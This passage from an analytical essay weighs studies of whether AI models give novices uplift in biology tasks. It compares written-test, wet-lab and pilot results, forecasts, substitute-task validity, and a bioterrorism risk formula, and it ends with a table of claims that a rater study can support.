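If people without models get 5% of answers right, Zhang and colleagues' interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a success rate of about 12% to 27% with models. People with models did better on seven of the study's eight sets of problems. On the other set, everyone received the published paper that contained the key information, and the scores were similar (0.53 with models and 0.58 without). This suggests that models helped largely by finding and explaining information, so they would give less uplift to people who already had it. The evidence is weak because the team accidentally left out part of that set's instructions.

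Models working alone often did better than the people using them. The novices also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions without anyone teaching them the techniques. The people who assessed their samples did not know which participants had used a model. The interval for the core tasks runs from a large fall in the success rate to more than a doubling. The later regression, combining all five tasks, predicts that model access would multiply success on a typical task by 1.42. Its 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the regression's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62.

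The same result is more informative in percentage points. The model group's success rate was 1.4 points lower, with a 95% interval from about −10 to 7 points. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial can't rule out a doubling, even though it provides good evidence against a gain of 10 points or more on the core tasks for these participants and models.

The model group made more partial progress. A larger share of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and the group finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

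Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory. With two attempts allowed, 4 of 5 people with ChatGPT o1 and 3 of 5 without it finished the procedure. An instrument then detected the intended product in 3 samples from the ChatGPT group and 2 from the other. If the model had no effect, chance would produce a lead at least that large half the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The results are consistent with uplift, as the team says, but equally consistent with no effect.

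### Why all three results can be true

A laboratory result requires practical skill as well as the knowledge needed for a written answer. Suppose that a model raises an amateur's chance of having correct petunia instructions from 20% to 60%, but only one amateur in ten can carry out correct instructions, with or without the model. The success rate then triples, from 2% to 6%. In a trial with 76 people per group, there would be about 1.5 successes without the model and 4.6 with it, a difference that would usually not be statistically significant.

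Practice can also shrink the effect. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study could attempt each task as often as they liked, so someone who started with poor instructions could learn from failures. A test that marks only the first written answer doesn't account for this learning.

The trials also differed in their participants, models and definitions of success, so their differing results don't mean that one of them must be wrong, and averaging them into a single figure for uplift in biology would be a mistake.

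In none of these studies did experts rate participants' written plans and researchers then check which plans worked, so none directly tests whether such ratings are accurate. Zhang and colleagues scored answers to set problems, and the laboratory trials measured physical results. In a direct test, specialists would rate 60 sets of petunia instructions before the participants followed them in a greenhouse, and researchers would then check whether the higher-rated instructions succeeded more often.

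Researchers would need to check whether ratings predict success both within each group and between the groups. Suppose that fluent prose adds a point to the rating of every set of instructions written with the model. The ratings could still predict success well among the model's users, and equally well among everyone else, while greatly exaggerating the difference between the two groups.

### Can experts foresee success?

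Forecasts of the laboratory trial provide some indirect evidence. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict its results before they knew them. Thirty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were specialists in biosecurity or virology. The median forecasts were:

| | Without models | With models |
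|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated both the novices and the models. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because experts forget how hard their routine work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. Although the virologists badly misjudged how many novices would succeed, they had a reasonable idea of how much the models would help. Their forecasts imply that models would multiply success by about 1.3, which is closer to the later estimate of 1.42 than the doubling that superforecasters predicted.

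Rating plans also differs from predicting a group's success rate, because the rater can look for errors in each plan. *Forecasting Social Science*, which covers 66 projects with known results, reports that people overestimated effects on average, but that the average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well. This suggests that experts may be better at comparisons than at absolute levels. If plan ratings work similarly, the ranking of the plans is more trustworthy than an estimate that 30% of them would succeed.

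Even people watching an attempt can misjudge it. In the Los Alamos pilot, seven participants passed every daily check by the end of their second attempt, but the instrument detected no product in two of their samples. A rater who sees only a written plan has much less information. An early version of the pilot used a chatbot with vision and speech, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that didn't have one. A specialist reading those instructions might not notice the mistake without knowing which machine the participant had.

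### Routes that the task leaves out

A trial has to set a particular task, but an offender can choose among several pathways. Paskov and colleagues found that specialists in uplift trials saw this limitation as unavoidable. One warned that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out "all the other pathways that you didn't study". Large uplift in a trial may also matter little in practice if no sensible offender would take the pathway tested.

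Hong and colleagues gave participants materials and a laboratory that was already set up, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Completing every task would therefore not have shown that a participant could manage the whole project alone. But the trial could also have missed uplift, because a model might be particularly helpful with the parts it left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

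Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to test whether a safe task is a good substitute for a dangerous one. Researchers would describe many tasks along the same dimensions and calculate how similar they are. They would then check whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on others of a given similarity. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest requiring an R² above 0.25, meaning the prediction explains more than a quarter of the variation in data not used to fit it.

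If success with petunias predicts success with tomatoes and roses, it is more reasonable to expect that it also predicts success with an untested plant. But an R² of 0.25 leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and no one has tested whether the prediction holds for the dangerous task. Two tasks may also match on every listed dimension but differ on an unlisted one, such as whether a mistake becomes visible in time to correct it.

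The difficulty of the substitute matters too. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody in the comparison group can finish, since an easy task leaves no room for improvement. But if the task is too hard, a trial may miss a real effect. The planners of the larger laboratory trial expected 18.8% of the comparison group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. The observed rate was much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Dividing a hard task into stages, which Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend, partly avoids this problem because it records partial progress.

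### Participants who are not offenders

The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial, about 81% of them undergraduates, earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. A determined offender might persist for longer than eight weeks, in which case the trial's success rates would underestimate their chance of success. They might also have worse equipment, no safe place to work and a constant fear of discovery, which would make the rates an overestimate. Neither effect shows how much the model would help them.

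Skill with AI matters as well. In the model group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees distinguished two questions that researchers often confuse: how much people gain from a model now, and how much they will gain after several years of learning to use it. Existing trials address the first. Developers who release a downloadable model also need to answer the second, because they can't withdraw the model later.

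An average can also hide the few people whose uplift matters most. Suppose a model enables one novice in 100 to do something they otherwise could not. A model group of 77 people would have only a 54% chance of including at least one such person, and even then, one extra success would not be statistically significant. Expert raters have an advantage here because they can examine an exceptional plan closely instead of relying on a difference between averages.

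Trials with novices also provide little evidence about people who already have most of the necessary skills and lack one piece of knowledge. One of the researchers behind the laboratory trial, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), argues that work on expert uplift should start now. Expert teams are harder to recruit, and success at a new design is harder to define than success at an established procedure, so studies of experts will probably depend more on ratings.

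### Models and comparisons that age

METR notes that developers launched four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so repeating it for every release is impractical. The three trials compared above all tested models that were available by mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times.

A model can be updated without a change of name. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone in the model group gets the update at the same time, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but the result then describes a product that changed over weeks rather than any single version.

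The comparison group's tools change too, since search engines increasingly have AI built in. Researchers can instead compare a new model with an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 for eight hours of work on speeding up a program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast.

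Like Reflection's comparison of Beam with another model, this design can miss small improvements that add up over time. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study called this a "boiling frog" problem. A group without AI, however unrealistic, provides a fixed baseline for measuring the total improvement.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest filling the gaps between trials with a regression that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. This would take little work, but there are very few trials to fit it to. The laboratory trial also suggests that a model can score high on benchmarks yet provide little practical uplift, so a regression fitted to written tasks might predict laboratory results badly.

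The trial's result is now weak evidence about current models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reanalysed participants' conversations from the trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. They report that 2026 models give more accurate advice, though this may not lead to more successes.

### Turning a capability gain into a risk estimate

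Suppose that researchers had established a real gain in laboratory success. They would still need to know how many attacks it might cause. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, offers a method for one narrow case, an individual or very small group trying to start an epidemic. It multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

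The values below are for people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM field. The scenario assumes AI enables an extra 10% of them to succeed in a laboratory and also helps people write satisfactory attack plans.

| Input | Before | After | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with the degree and enough money | 20 million | 20 million | High |
| L: share who could succeed in a laboratory | 1% | 11% | Low |
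| O: share who could also overcome obstacles such as detection | 33% | 33% | Medium |
| R: share of those who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million | Low |
| E: chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | Low |
| D: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

Multiplying the first five inputs gives an annual probability of about 0.04% before and 0.87% after, a 22-fold increase. The gain in laboratory success multiplies the risk by 11, and the assumption that twice as many capable people would try doubles it.

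Righetti makes similar calculations for biologists with doctorates and for everyone else, then runs simulations that draw each input from a range of plausible values. The median annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Multiplying the central values for all three groups instead gives about 0.17% and 1.4%. If the share of people who try stays the same, the 1.4% falls to about 0.8%.

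Of these inputs, an uplift trial can estimate only L and perhaps part of O. It provides no information about how many people want to start an epidemic. Righetti based R and E partly on historical cases and expert opinion, and both remain judgements however precisely researchers measure laboratory success. Even A, which uses official statistics, requires assumptions about equipment costs and about how to scale American figures to the rest of the world.

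One threshold in the scenario requires a panel to give the attack plans an average rating of 7 out of 9, on a scale like the one in RAND's trial. But the report's summary table shows the same operational success rate before and after the plans reach that score. The calculation therefore doesn't show how much more likely a plan is to succeed when its rating rises by a point, which someone interpreting a rater study would most like to know.

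Eleven reviewers, six of them subject specialists, gave their own estimates, and the median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. This is fairly close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers made their estimates while reviewing the report, so their judgements were not fully independent of it.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine that a future laboratory trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory therefore slightly more than doubled the estimated risk, whereas in Righetti's formula, multiplying L by five for everyone would multiply the risk by five. A smaller relative increase makes sense because the forecasters were also considering accidental releases, many of which would presumably involve trained staff who would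 not need a model's help.

When risk is calculated by multiplying factors, the rarity of people who want to commit such attacks keeps the absolute risk small but does not reduce the proportion by which uplift increases it. Some people argue that this rarity means uplift hardly matters, but that also depends on the size of the harm. A tenfold increase in a tiny chance may matter a great deal if the harm is an epidemic rather than minor fraud.

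The formula also treats people who would attack as typical of their educational group. If they are unusually capable, many could already succeed without AI, so it would add less. Even good instructions might not help them if they are unusually disorganised. Ratings can't narrow this uncertainty, though police and intelligence records might.

### Early warning or exaggerated danger

Some researchers treat gains in written work as an early warning. Models can improve at explaining a procedure before people learn to use the explanations well. A practical trial may also take a year to organise, so the model may have been public for months before the trial shows a clear effect. The greater partial progress in the laboratory trial supports this concern. So does the finding that incorrect advice hindered people, because developers keep making models more accurate.

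Others think that gains on written tasks exaggerate the danger because the main obstacle is a lack of practical skill. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Outsiders, including expert raters, may similarly overestimate how much fluent instructions help.

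The second view fits the laboratory results of 2025 better, but it is weaker as a prediction. Hong and colleagues had expected the cell-growing task to be difficult for people without a teacher, yet more than half of the comparison group completed it. Evidently, people can learn some skills from written or recorded instructions even though experts describe this as impossible. A lack of practical skill also cannot explain failures that began with a model recommending the wrong materials.

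Researchers do not yet know whether rated gains give early warning of practical ones. To find out, they would have to rate plans and measure practical results for several generations of models, then see whether the ratings rose first. Until they do, a large rated gain is a good reason to run a practical trial and, where the possible harm is severe, to strengthen safeguards in the meantime, but it is a poor basis for predicting the number of attacks.

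### Claims that a rater study can support

The table assumes a study that randomly assigned access to a model, blinded its raters and gave each rater equal numbers of plans from both groups.

| Claim | Does the study support it? | Reason or further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Access to this model raised these participants' average ratings | Yes | The confidence interval has to exclude zero |
| The average gain in ratings is smaller than 1 point | Yes | The whole interval has to lie below 1 point |
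| Plans made with the model are more likely to work | With added assumptions | Ratings have to predict success, and fluent writing must not inflate one group's scores |
| Other novices would gain about as much | With added assumptions | They need similar skills, motivation, time and alternative tools |
| A newer model would help at least as much | With added assumptions | It has to be at least as useful for the task and no more likely to refuse |
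| The annual risk of an attack has risen by a stated amount | With many added assumptions | Someone has to estimate practical success, intent, access to materials and detection |
| People with the model can carry out their plans | No | Nobody tried |
| The model can't help anyone cause serious harm | No | The study covers a few routes and may miss rare, capable users |
| The model has already caused more attacks | No | This requires evidence about real incidents and what the offenders could have done without it |
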